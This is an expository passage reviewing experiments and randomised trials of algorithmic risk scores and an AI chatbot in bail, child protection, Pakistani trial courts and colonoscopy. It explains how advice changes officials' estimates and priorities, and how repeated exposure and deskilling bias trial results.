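In the United States, Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied how people without legal training use risk scores for criminal defendants. For *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), they asked 554 online participants to estimate the risk that each of 25 defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate. All the defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew each one's outcome and avoided the selective labels problem.

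Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 minus the square of its error, so a perfect estimate scores 1. The algorithm's advice raised participants' average score from 0.756 to 0.786, but the algorithm alone averaged 0.807, and most participants would have done better by copying its estimates. Participants could not tell how accurate or fair the algorithm was, and those who were more confident in their own estimates tended to do worse.

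Green and Chen measured the algorithm's influence by how far it moved the average estimate for each defendant towards its own, a measure similar to the weight of advice. When the algorithm's estimate was lower than the average unaided estimate, participants moved about 60% of the way towards it for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, they moved 68% of the way for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants.

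The effect on the estimates themselves was small. Where the algorithm pointed to a higher risk, it raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant when the researchers analysed each estimate separately, but not when they averaged the estimates for each defendant.

Participants also went above the algorithm's risk estimate more often for Black defendants (30% of the time) than for white defendants (22%). The researchers traced this mainly to participants raising the estimated risk of defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed hearings. These were more common among the Black defendants, and the algorithm had already taken them into account. An official could double-count in this way without thinking about race.

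An overall measure of accuracy would not have shown any of this. With the advice, participants closed about 59% of the gap between their unaided score and the algorithm's, and the figure was almost the same for Black and white defendants.

### Better predictions and harsher decisions

A judge who knows a defendant's exact risk still has to decide how much risk justifies jail. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a risk score changes how people weigh risk as well as how they estimate it. Their 2,140 participants, again without special training, made decisions about either bail or government loans for home improvements. Reducing risk competes with defendants' liberty in bail decisions and with helping people on low incomes in loan decisions. The algorithm gave only a percentage and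 did not recommend a decision.

Comparing decisions made with and without the score would not show why the score changed them. If participants are more likely to jail a man after seeing his score, they may have revised their estimate of his risk, or they may have become less willing to accept the same risk. Earlier research could not distinguish between these explanations. Green and Chen mention an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in simulated cases. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one, but the experiment did not show why.

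The obvious solution is to ask each participant for both an estimate and a decision. But asking about risk would itself make people think about risk, with or without a score. The researchers therefore randomly divided participants into four groups. Two groups estimated risk, one with the algorithm and one without, and the other two made decisions, again one with the algorithm and one without. The average estimate for a defendant in one group then stood in for the risk that the corresponding decision-makers had perceived. Leaving aside adjustments for repeated decisions, the analysis fits this equation:

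log-odds of detention = a + b × risk + c × score + d × risk × score

Here "risk" is the perceived risk, and "score" is 1 if participants saw the algorithm's estimate and 0 otherwise. If the algorithm changes only people's estimates of risk, c and d are both zero, because people still treat the same perceived risk the same way. A positive c means they have become harsher at every level of risk, and a positive d means they react more strongly as risk rises.

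Suppose that participants without the algorithm detain 35% of defendants whose risk they put at 40%, and 25% of those whose risk they put at 30%. They put one man's risk at 40%, but the algorithm correctly persuades people that it is only 30%. If nothing else changes, his chance of detention should fall from 35% to 25%. If it stays at 35%, people have become harsher at the same perceived risk, and he gains nothing from the better prediction.

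Green and Chen found shifts of this kind in both settings. In the bail cases, participants who saw the algorithm's estimates reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk. In the loan cases, they became more cautious at every level of risk. The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had changed only participants' estimates of risk. Compared with this simulation, the shift in priorities increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced the amount of government aid by 8.3%.

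Measures of predictive accuracy cannot detect this shift, because they compare estimates with outcomes and leave out what people do with the estimates. The shift amounts to a change in ℓ, the weight of a false positive relative to a false negative. To minimise R, the weighted sum of errors, a judge should detain a defendant when the risk exceeds ℓ / (1 + ℓ), which is 50% if ℓ is 1. If she starts detaining people at 33% after seeing risk scores, she is acting as if ℓ had fallen to 0.5 and a needless detention mattered half as much as before, although no legislature decided that it should.

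Closer agreement about risk could also explain the bail result. Suppose everybody detains defendants whose risk they put above 50%, and their estimates for one man average 60%. If the estimates vary widely, many people will put his risk below 50% and release him. If an algorithm brings the estimates closer together, nearly everyone will detain him, although nobody's priorities have changed. Because the analysis uses average estimates, this could look like a stronger reaction to risk. It would not explain the loan result, because closer agreement should reduce rejections of low-risk applicants, and participants became more cautious about those applicants too.

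Online volunteers are also very different from judges, who see defendants in person and have firm habits. Green and Chen point out that professionals show many of the same biases as everyone else, but it is not known how large these effects are in a real court or loan office.

### Human oversight as a remedy for biased advice

Lawmakers require human oversight of algorithms in the hope that a person will notice unfair advice and correct it. The EDPS calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Whether the professionals in Italy and Germany met this standard depends on what they are compared with. With the generic system, they discriminated against women more than professionals did without advice. However, the system strongly favoured men, and they followed it so rarely that they must have discriminated much less than it would have if it had decided alone.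 But their independence also weakened the effect of the fair system's advice.

The EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concluded from this experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim. The second is true when an employer gives a biased system to people who used to decide alone. But if the biased system used to decide alone, putting people in charge of it would probably reduce discrimination.

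The experiments found different levels of reliance on advice. The Dutch participants mostly ignored the score, and the hiring and lending professionals gave it little weight, while Green and Chen's participants moved more than halfway towards it. Much of the difference may come from what other evidence participants had. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that contradicted the score, whereas Green and Chen's had a few facts about a stranger and little idea how to turn them into a percentage. Overworked officials whose files contain little information may be closer to Green and Chen's participants than to the Dutch ones.

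The experiments also conflict on whether awareness of bias helps. The hiring and lending professionals knew that the generic system could lead them to discriminate, but followed it as often as others followed the fair one. The Dutch civil servants relied less on an algorithm than on human experts, although nobody had warned them about this particular algorithm. Perhaps they had learned more from a national scandal that brought down a government than the professionals learned from a sentence in their instructions. The professionals also stood to lose money by ignoring the advice, while the civil servants could protect El Amrani without losing anything themselves.

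Green and Chen's results point to a harm that even a careful and fair-minded official overseeing a tool could miss. She can find an error in the tool's estimate by comparing it with the file, but that check won't reveal a shift in her own priorities, and each of her decisions may look reasonable by itself. To detect the shift, her agency would have to compare many decisions made with and without the tool, and see whether officials who use it demand more safety before they release a defendant or approve a loan.

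## Randomised trials in courts and child protection

Researchers have run randomised trials of decision-support tools for bail decisions in Wisconsin, child protection in Colorado and trial courts in Pakistan, and followed what happened to the defendants, the children and the caseload.

### Thirty months of bail hearings in Dane County

The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The county had worried about racial disparities in its criminal justice system, and it designed the trial with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that had funded the PSA's development, also took part.

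The PSA's developers wanted a points table that could be used anywhere in the United States without an interview. The PSA's two risk scores and its violence flag are calculated the same way everywhere, but each county writes its own formula, called a decision-making framework (DMF), for turning them into a recommendation. Dane County's formula covered supervision after release as well as bail.

The trial concerned people who were still in custody at their first hearing, normally within 48 hours of arrest. In half of the hearings, chosen by a method similar to a coin toss, the judge (officially a commissioner) received a paper printout of the tool's scores and recommendation. The prosecution and defence also had access to the printout, so the trial measures the tool's effect on the whole hearing, including what the lawyers argued. Their access somewhat weakens the assumption that the advice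 affects a defendant only through the judge's decision, because a defence lawyer could tell the client the prediction.

At the time, the county was also bringing first hearings forward, sending more text reminders, testing defendants for drugs less often and issuing more citations in place of arrests. Comparing the years before and after the tool arrived would have mixed the effects of these changes with those of the tool. The trial avoided this problem because the changes applied to both groups.

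#### The interim data

The published analyses are easy to confuse because the most recent one uses early data. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, covered 2,262 arrests from the first 12 months and followed each defendant for one year. They estimated that this was about 20% of the information the trial would produce, and warned against firm conclusions. The judge's decisions had moved slightly towards the printout's recommendations, and the type and amount of bail clearly varied less.

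In a 2025 *PNAS* paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues use interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, to illustrate their method. They do not present the results as the trial's final findings. The advice raised the judge's agreement with the formula by 5.6 percentage points but did not improve the judge's accuracy, and using the formula alone would have led to more needless cash bail.

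The data favour the judge over the formula for anyone who considers a needless cash bail order at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and none favoured the formula.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for types of case in which the advice was worth giving, and found them only where both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Giving the advice only in those cases would have cut the error rate by about 1 percentage point compared with never giving it.

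Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts as the PSA and told to choose between release and cash bail. The researchers used only one prompt, and Meta released the model in 2024, so the result doesn't show how current models would decide.

#### The final report

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, analysed the full trial with two years of follow-up. They again found modest movement towards the advice. People with high scores received cash bail more often when the judge had the printout, and people with low scores received it less often. The shift is easiest to see among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime:

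| Decision at a new-crime score of 5 | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 25% | 23% |

These decisions did not lead to less crime. In the trial as a whole, 28% of defendants whose hearings included the tool had new criminal activity before their cases ended, compared with 27% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

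Danser and colleagues conclude that the tool did no harm. That is slightly too favourable, since 13 more in every 100 defendants with a score of 5 had to find money for bail, with no measurable gain in safety for the county.

They offer two explanations for the lack of effect, and call both best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high risk scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. The selective labels problem may exaggerate this weakness. If the high-scoring people who got out were mostly those the judge had good reason to trust, the score will look less informative than it is.

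The other explanation is that bail itself deters very few people. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a signature bond but not under cash bail. The printout moved 13 in 100 defendants with a score of 5 from a signature bond to cash bail. If the 5% estimate applies to defendants with that score, the printout would have prevented 13 × 0.05 = 0.65 offences per 100 of them. Few trials could detect such a small change, and the more lenient decisions for low-scoring defendants would have offset part of it.

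The low deterrence figure also reduces the expected benefit of a "correct" cash bail order. About a quarter of the defendants in the interim data were arrested again. If cash bail deters 5% of all defendants, ordering it for everyone would prevent only about a fifth of those arrests.

Ineffective bail cannot explain why the judge's accuracy did not improve, because the *PNAS* paper's error rate counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend if released, whether or not it stops them. The cause must be weak predictions, the small number of decisions that changed, or the judge following the advice in the wrong cases. The explanation matters because a better algorithm could fix weak predictions, but no algorithm can help much with a choice between two orders that have nearly the same effect.

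### A risk score for child protection teams

Social workers who investigate suspected abuse may have more influence over what happens next. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills tested a risk score in one of Colorado's largest counties. Their paper, *Better Together*, has the same title as the hiring study described earlier. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers in the county review new reports of abuse and neglect. They have only minutes to decide whether to investigate a family, and they investigate about 30% of reports.

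The tool estimates the probability that the agency will place a child in foster care within two years and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a probability below 0.5%, 15 means 14%, and 20 means 48%. Given one child whom the agency later placed in foster care and one whom it did not, the tool ranks the first child higher about 76% of the time.

Most of the score's predictive power comes from the household's earlier dealings with the agency, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves. The score does not take the new allegation into account, a limitation that the workers' training stressed. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. It does not require one for a child with a long history and a high score if the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

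The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. A computer assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. The teams did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

#### Effects on the children

An agency's records are a poor measure of abuse, because investigators find it only in the homes they visit. Grimon and Mills therefore used hospital records from the whole state, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated. They counted six kinds of hospital visits associated with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report to exclude medical checks that the agency had prompted.

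| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −6.9 | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.585 |

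(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. A visit can count in more than one row.)

All six measures fell, and injuries fell by 21%. None of the changes meets the usual standard of p < 0.05 by itself, but an index that weights the six equally fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children with index values in the top 1% of the sample fell by 60%.

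This evidence is encouraging but not strong. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index or the analysis of extreme cases. When they instead counted each relevant visit once, the p-value rose to 0.100. The abstract of an earlier version of *Better Together* gave the fall in injuries as 29%. New reports to the agency did not fall measurably, though this may depend as much on who reports families as on how the children are doing.

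The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children whose scores the teams should have seen. These children did about as well as those in the comparison group, which supports the result.

#### Effects on the decisions

The teams investigated no more families with the tool than without it. More surprisingly, they did not shift their investigations towards children with high scores. Someone who measured the tool's influence by how often decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that the teams ignored the tool.

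Grimon and Mills looked instead at the children whom the teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment means that the two groups of children start out at equal risk. If the uninvestigated children in one group later suffer less harm, that group's teams must have been better at recognising who was safe, provided the uninvestigated children in both groups were otherwise treated the same. When teams had the tool, these children scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on the harm index (standard error 0.033). Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when they did not.

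Better choices could therefore explain why the children did better, but only if investigations were very effective. The teams chose not to investigate about 70% of the children. If potential harm among these children fell by 0.06, it must have risen by about 0.06 × 70 / 30 = 0.14 among the investigated 30%, because average potential harm is the same in both groups. The overall fall of 0.05 implies that the investigated children still ended up slightly better off than their counterparts without the tool, so the investigations must have prevented all of the extra harm and a little more. Given the margins of error, both the improvement in choices and the benefit to children could be smaller.

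The score improved decisions that did not follow it, and Grimon and Mills suggest this is because it saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new. The teams' notes fit this explanation, since teams with the tool mentioned siblings or custody more often and used more words about timing, such as "prior" and "new". The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, including those in which teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But the score may simply have reminded workers to think about family history. Showing some teams a short written summary of that history without a number would separate the two explanations.

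The evidence on equality is weaker. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly statistically significant reduction in the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others. Grimon and Mills later traced this to an error in how they had used their statistical software, and the corrected reductions could be due to chance. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores, and with the tool the gap almost disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

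#### A second county

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a trial covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors used a risk score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at the highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

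In Northampton, decisions moved towards the score. Fewer later reports are good news if the services made homes safer, but they are harder to interpret if they result from the extra foster placements, because a child who no longer lives at home cannot be reported for neglect there. Unnecessary removal is also a serious harm. In Colorado, the teams did not increase any measured intervention overall, so the improvement, if real, is easier to welcome.

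### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested a chatbot that answers judges' questions instead of giving a fixed recommendation for each case. They built the chatbot, JudgeGPT, with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, and it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and writes a footnoted answer from the ten most relevant passages. A judge can use it to look up a precedent, tidy a paragraph or draft a whole order.

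The trial included 1,559 volunteers from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three arms, with most in the first because the academy wanted as many judges as possible to have the tool and the training.

| Arm | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and a course on using it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
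| JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General course only | 182 | Comparison group | Comparison group |

Training made a large difference to adoption and changed how judges used the chatbot. Those who took the specific course used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where an invented answer is harder to catch. In the comparison group, 55% of the judges who answered a later survey already called themselves frequent users of generative AI. The trial therefore compared JudgeGPT with ordinary practice, which for many judges already included other chatbots.

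#### The rise in resolved cases

The best-known result is a 6.3% increase in the number of cases that courts resolved. It does not come from a direct comparison of the three arms, because Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge, and the latest counts available were for 2024, before the two smaller arms began their courses in February 2025.

Using records from 2021 to 2024, Mehmood and colleagues compared the change in resolved cases between districts where they had assigned higher and lower shares of judges to the JudgeGPT course in March 2024. They estimated that a district with the median share, about 20%, resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have if none of its judges had been assigned. The average district resolved about 29,200 cases a year.

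The volunteers who received the early course were chosen at random, but the number of judges who volunteered in each district was not random. Districts with many keen judges might have sped up even without the course. This is less likely because the districts looked similar beforehand and the researchers found little sign of diverging trends in earlier years, but it remains possible.

The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. If 20% of the judges produce a rise of 6.3%, each must resolve roughly 32% more cases, unless their colleagues speed up too. Judges in the study decided about 115 cases a month on average, so a 32% increase is about 37 extra cases a month, or some 340 over 40 weeks. Judges who took the JudgeGPT course sent a little over 200 prompts each in the first 40 weeks. More than one extra resolved case per prompt seems a lot for a tool used mainly for research and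 drafting. The course may have improved the judges' work in other ways, or the difference between districts may be partly or wholly due to something other than the course.

#### How the researchers measured quality

Mehmood and colleagues checked whether the faster decisions were also worse. In districts with more trained judges, appeals fell by less than 1% of the average of 19 per 1,000 resolved cases. These were appeals within the district courts, and nobody yet knows how many of the decisions higher courts will reverse.

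The researchers also collected about 4,000 written judgments. They had a language model compare the quality of judgments each judge wrote before and after the course. The model rated the later judgment better about 59% of the time for judges who used JudgeGPT after the specific course, and 42% of the time in the comparison group. The difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Two Pakistani lawyers who assessed a sample of these pairs agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time.

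This is a reasonable check on the model's ratings of quality, but the analysis of quality covers only 259 judges, who submitted the judgments themselves as part of the course. Those who had learned to use JudgeGPT may have chosen their most polished work. A language model may also give higher ratings to text that another language model helped to write, and the treated judges' submissions contained more such text.

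The original plan gave the quality of judgments a larger role. *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the trial's public entry in the AEA RCT Registry as it stood that May, lists quality as a primary outcome, which the researchers planned to measure from a random sample of 50 judgments per judge before and after training. The number of resolved cases was a secondary outcome, which they would study if the data became available. Mehmood and colleagues say that working with the judiciary forced some changes and gave them records they had not expected. They list the departures from the plan in an appendix.

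Even if the 6.3% is accurate, it measures productivity, not the quality of judges' decisions. Suppose a judge needs four hours to write a judgment in a land dispute, and JudgeGPT cuts this to two. If she awards the land to the same person as before, the decision is no more likely to be right, and if it is wrong, the rightful owner loses sooner. Speed still has value in a country with 2.26 million pending cases, where people may wait years for a ruling. But to find out whether JudgeGPT makes judges more accurate, a court would need cases with known answers, or independent lawyers to review a random sample of decisions without knowing which judges had the tool.

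### What the trials randomised and what they could observe

| Trial | What chance decided | Who used the advice | Outcomes the researchers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Which hearings came with a printout | A bail judge | Bail decisions, days in jail, missed hearings, new arrests |
| Colorado | Which households' scores appeared on the screen | About 170 social workers, in teams | Investigations, hospital visits, later reports |
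| Pakistan | Which judges received a chatbot and which course they took | 1,559 trial judges | Use of the chatbot and survey answers for each judge; resolved cases and appeals for each district |

When hearings are randomly assigned, the same judge decides with and without the advice, so a difference between the two groups cannot come from one judge being stricter than another. Grimon and Mills point out that early published work on the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge, and other judges may respond to the advice quite differently. Their own trial randomised households because many families are reported more than once. If each report had been randomised separately, most families with several reports would have had the score shown at least once, and the researchers could not have compared children whose scores the teams always saw with children whose scores they never saw.

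In Pakistan the researchers had to randomise judges rather than cases, because a judge can't take a course for only half of their cases. This design suits a question about training, but it requires results for each judge. The researchers had them for logins and attitudes but not for resolved cases.

The outcomes also differ in how much they depend on the officials. A doctor who treats a broken arm usually does not know whether a child protection team saw a risk score, so hospital records are a more independent test than the agency's own files. An arrest depends on where the police look as well as on what the defendant does. Judges resolve cases themselves, so the number of resolved cases can rise without benefiting anyone outside the court.

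None of these trials shows whether advice works in general. The contrast between Colorado and Dane County may have less to do with the algorithms than with the decisions they informed. A visit from an investigator can lead to help for the family or to a child's removal from danger, while cash bail apparently changed the behaviour of about one defendant in twenty. The settings also differed in ways that neither trial varied. The Colorado workers discussed each case in a group and received a score without a recommendation, while the judge in Dane County decided alone and received both a score and a recommendation.

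## How repeated use changes what a trial measures

In a trial that randomises hearings, as in Dane County, the same judge decides some cases with advice and others without it, and can remember the advice from earlier hearings. A judge who notices that a formula always recommends cash bail after two missed court dates can apply the same rule in hearings without advice. The two groups of decisions then become more alike, and the trial understates the effect of the advice. If the judge instead gets used to the advice and reads files less carefully, decisions without it get worse, and the trial makes the advice look better than it is.

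Results from the hearings with advice can also be misleading. A court that adopts a tool normally uses it in every case, and a judge who sees a recommendation in every hearing may treat it differently from a judge who sees one in every second hearing.

### Advice in half the cases and advice in all of them

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three ways a judge's response to advice could depend on earlier cases. In each model, the judge has a decision in mind and some chance of switching to the recommendation if it differs.

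- Exposure: the chance rises with the share of earlier cases that came with advice, because people like to decide consistently and may disregard a source that is only sometimes available.
- Limited capacity: the chance falls as the judge sees more high-risk predictions, because a judge can act on only so many of them.
- Low trust: the chance falls as the judge sees more wrong predictions. This requires officials to learn the outcomes quickly, which bail judges rarely do.

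The exposure model can be written as

chance of switching = b + a × (share of earlier cases with advice)

where b is the chance for a judge who has seen no advice before, and a is the most that exposure can add. Suppose a judge alone would order cash bail in 20% of hearings. A formula recommends it in the same hearings and in another 20%, so the two disagree in 20 of every 100. Let b be 0.2 and a be 0.4. In a trial that provides advice in half of the hearings, the chance of switching settles at 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the advice adds 8 cash bail orders per 100 hearings. If the court then provides it in every hearing, the chance rises to 0.6 and the advice adds 12. The trial has missed a third of the effect.

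With limited capacity, the trial instead overstates the effect of full use. Suppose the chance of switching is 0.5 minus 0.4 times the share of hearings in which the judge has seen a recommendation of cash bail. That share is 20% in the trial and 40% in full use, so the chance falls from 0.42 to 0.34. The trial measures 8.4 extra orders per 100 hearings, but full use would produce only 6.8.

Researchers tested the Dane County data for carry-over and found none, but Raji and Liu argue that this test could not have detected the patterns in their models. The test checked whether the order of earlier cases with and without advice made a difference. After enough hearings, the share with advice stays close to one half whatever the order, so the judge's responsiveness barely changes. The data then don't show how the judge would respond if every case came with advice.

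The researchers also reran the Dane County data with two or three simulated judges who followed these rules. Changing how the advice was divided among the judges altered its estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. Because the researchers programmed the judges' behaviour, this result points to a possible problem with the trial design but isn't evidence of how real judges respond. They propose randomising at two levels, so that some judges receive advice much more often than others.

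### Four effects of the same advice

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates the effects that a single average combines. It compares the same decision under four histories of exposure to the algorithm. The error rates here are invented.

| The official's history | Errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Has never had advice | 20 |
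| Receives advice for the first time | 16 |
| Has always had advice and still has it | 22 |
| Has always had advice and has just lost it | 25 |

The immediate effect compares first-time advice with no advice, and here it is 16 − 20 = −4, or four fewer errors. The habituation effect compares long use with first use, 22 − 16 = +6. The global effect compares long use with no use at all, 22 − 20 = +2. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because the error rate at first use cancels out:

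(16 − 20) + (22 − 16) = 22 − 20

An agency that tested the tool on newcomers would adopt it, and would end up with more errors than before.

The skilling effect is the result for officials who have just lost the advice minus the result for officials who never had it, here 25 − 20 = +5. In this example, officials have become worse at working alone, which researchers call deskilling. The effect can be negative if people learn from the advice.

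A trial that randomises cases would give misleading error rates for both groups here. Suppose that officials who receive advice in half of their cases undergo half of each change. They make 16 + 3 = 19 errors per 100 cases with advice and 20 + 2.5 = 22.5 without it. The trial would report that the advice prevents 3.5 errors per 100 cases, although lasting use causes 2. If the agency instead tested the tool by switching it off for a day, errors would rise from 22 to 25 per 100 cases, and the agency would wrongly conclude that it could not do without the tool.

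#### Reasons for habituation

Knowing the immediate and habituation effects separately can help an agency decide what to do. If advice does harm at first but helps later, officials probably need a clearer display, or practice before they use the advice on real cases. If it helps at first but less later, officials may have started to accept all of the advice or ignore all of it. Accepting and ignoring it require different remedies, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing officials to find out which has happened.

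They also propose looking only at cases in which the advice changes the decision. In the example, officials might at first give way to the advice in 10 of 100 cases. If the advice is right in 7 and wrong in 3, this prevents a net 4 errors. After long use, they might give way in 20 cases, with the advice right in 9 and wrong in 11, which adds a net 2 errors. Had the advice still been right in 70% of the cases where they gave way, it would have prevented a net 8 errors. So as long as advice never pushes officials away from what it recommends, habituation can turn a benefit into a harm only if they also get worse at choosing when to give way.

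The effect of an algorithm can change over time for reasons other than habituation. Its immediate effect may be smaller in the twelfth month than in the first because officials have gained experience, the cases have become harder or the agency has run short of money. A trial in which everybody starts on the same day cannot separate these causes from habituation.

Wang and Baiocchi calculate how much the estimate from a trial that randomises cases would differ from the global effect under three simple patterns of behaviour. The figures below are calculated from their formulas for a tool that is right 80% of the time, in a long trial with advice in half of the cases.

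| What constant use does to agreement with the advice | Error in the estimated gain in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Automation bias: raises it by 20 percentage points | 6 points too low |
| Alert fatigue: lowers it by 4 points | 1.2 points too high |
| Better judgement of the advice: raises it by 20 points when the advice is right, lowers it by 20 when it is wrong | 10 points too low |

The first row implies that growing automation bias is beneficial. This is because officials' agreement in the model does not depend on whether the advice is right, so anyone who agrees more often with a tool that is usually right will be right more often. But real officials who stop checking also stop overriding the tool's mistakes, so the row is a poor guide to the harm automation bias can do.

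### Starting and stopping at different times

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi randomise officials instead of cases, and vary when each official starts or stops receiving advice. They call this a stepped double wedge design, after the two staircases in its timetable. The last column below applies their formula for group sizes to a trial with 100 judges and three periods. The formula minimises the worst-case total error of the estimates.

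| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Advice | Advice | Advice | 19 |
| Never | None | None | None | 23 |
| Start in period 2 | None | Advice | Advice | 16 |
| Start in period 3 | None | None | Advice | 18 |
| Stop in period 2 | Advice | None | None | 11 |
| Stop in period 3 | Advice | Advice | None | 13 |

In period 3, the difference between the "always" and "never" groups gives the global effect. The difference between judges who have just started and the "never" group gives the immediate effect, and the difference between the "always" group and those new starters gives the habituation effect. The difference between judges who have just stopped and the "never" group gives the skilling effect. All the groups work through the same period, so a change in the law or in the mix of cases affects every group. In the paper, each period is a single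 decision. If a court used months instead, "first use" would mean the first month, which would already include some habituation.

The design makes estimates less precise because each comparison uses only some of the judges. The estimate of the global effect uses 73 of the 100 judges in period 2, because those who will start or stop receiving advice in period 3 have not yet switched, but only 42 in period 3. A trial that gave 50 judges advice throughout and the other 50 none would use all 100, and its margin of error in period 3 would be about a third smaller.

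Compared with randomising cases, the staggered design removes a bias but adds random error, because judges differ from one another. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately only with enough decision-makers: about 175 if constant use raised agreement by 20 percentage points, 833 for a rise of 10 points and 3,678 for a rise of 5. It needed even more under alert fatigue. A smaller staggered trial could still be worthwhile if the agency mainly wants to know about skill, which a trial that randomises cases cannot measure without further assumptions about behaviour.

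A county with one bail judge could not use the design, because even three periods require six groups. Judges in the "never" group may also learn the tool's rules, or pick up opinions about it, from colleagues. The researchers would then have to randomise whole courthouses and include many more of them. The framework also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout and recommends a definite decision. Pakistan had enough judges for such a trial, but a chatbot that writes a new answer to every question does not meet these assumptions.

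### A review of 274 trials

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. They found 274 trials in 246 papers. In every trial, at least some people received advice more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect of the advice changed with use or continued after researchers took it away.

About three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and just over half concerned medicine. Researchers randomized which people received advice in 69% of the trials and which decisions came with advice in 19%. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each. In most of the simulations, 89 people are too few for the staggered design to improve the estimate of the global effect, and 28 decisions may be too few for habits to form.

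Elicit, an AI research tool, searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data, which one of the researchers checked. She corrected the answer about repeated use for 36 trials, 22 of them from "no" to "yes". The tool may also have wrongly rejected some papers that nobody checked, so the 18.6% is approximate. Only a very large error would change the conclusion that most trials do not address repeated use.

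### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement of skill after exposure to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

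| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A trial that compared only the last two rows would show a gain of about 3 points from the AI. But detection with the AI was about 3 points lower than in the first row, before the AI was introduced. Both smaller differences could be due to chance, but they illustrate the problem with a control group that has already used the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this problem may explain part of the average 8.1-point benefit in a pooled analysis of earlier randomised trials.

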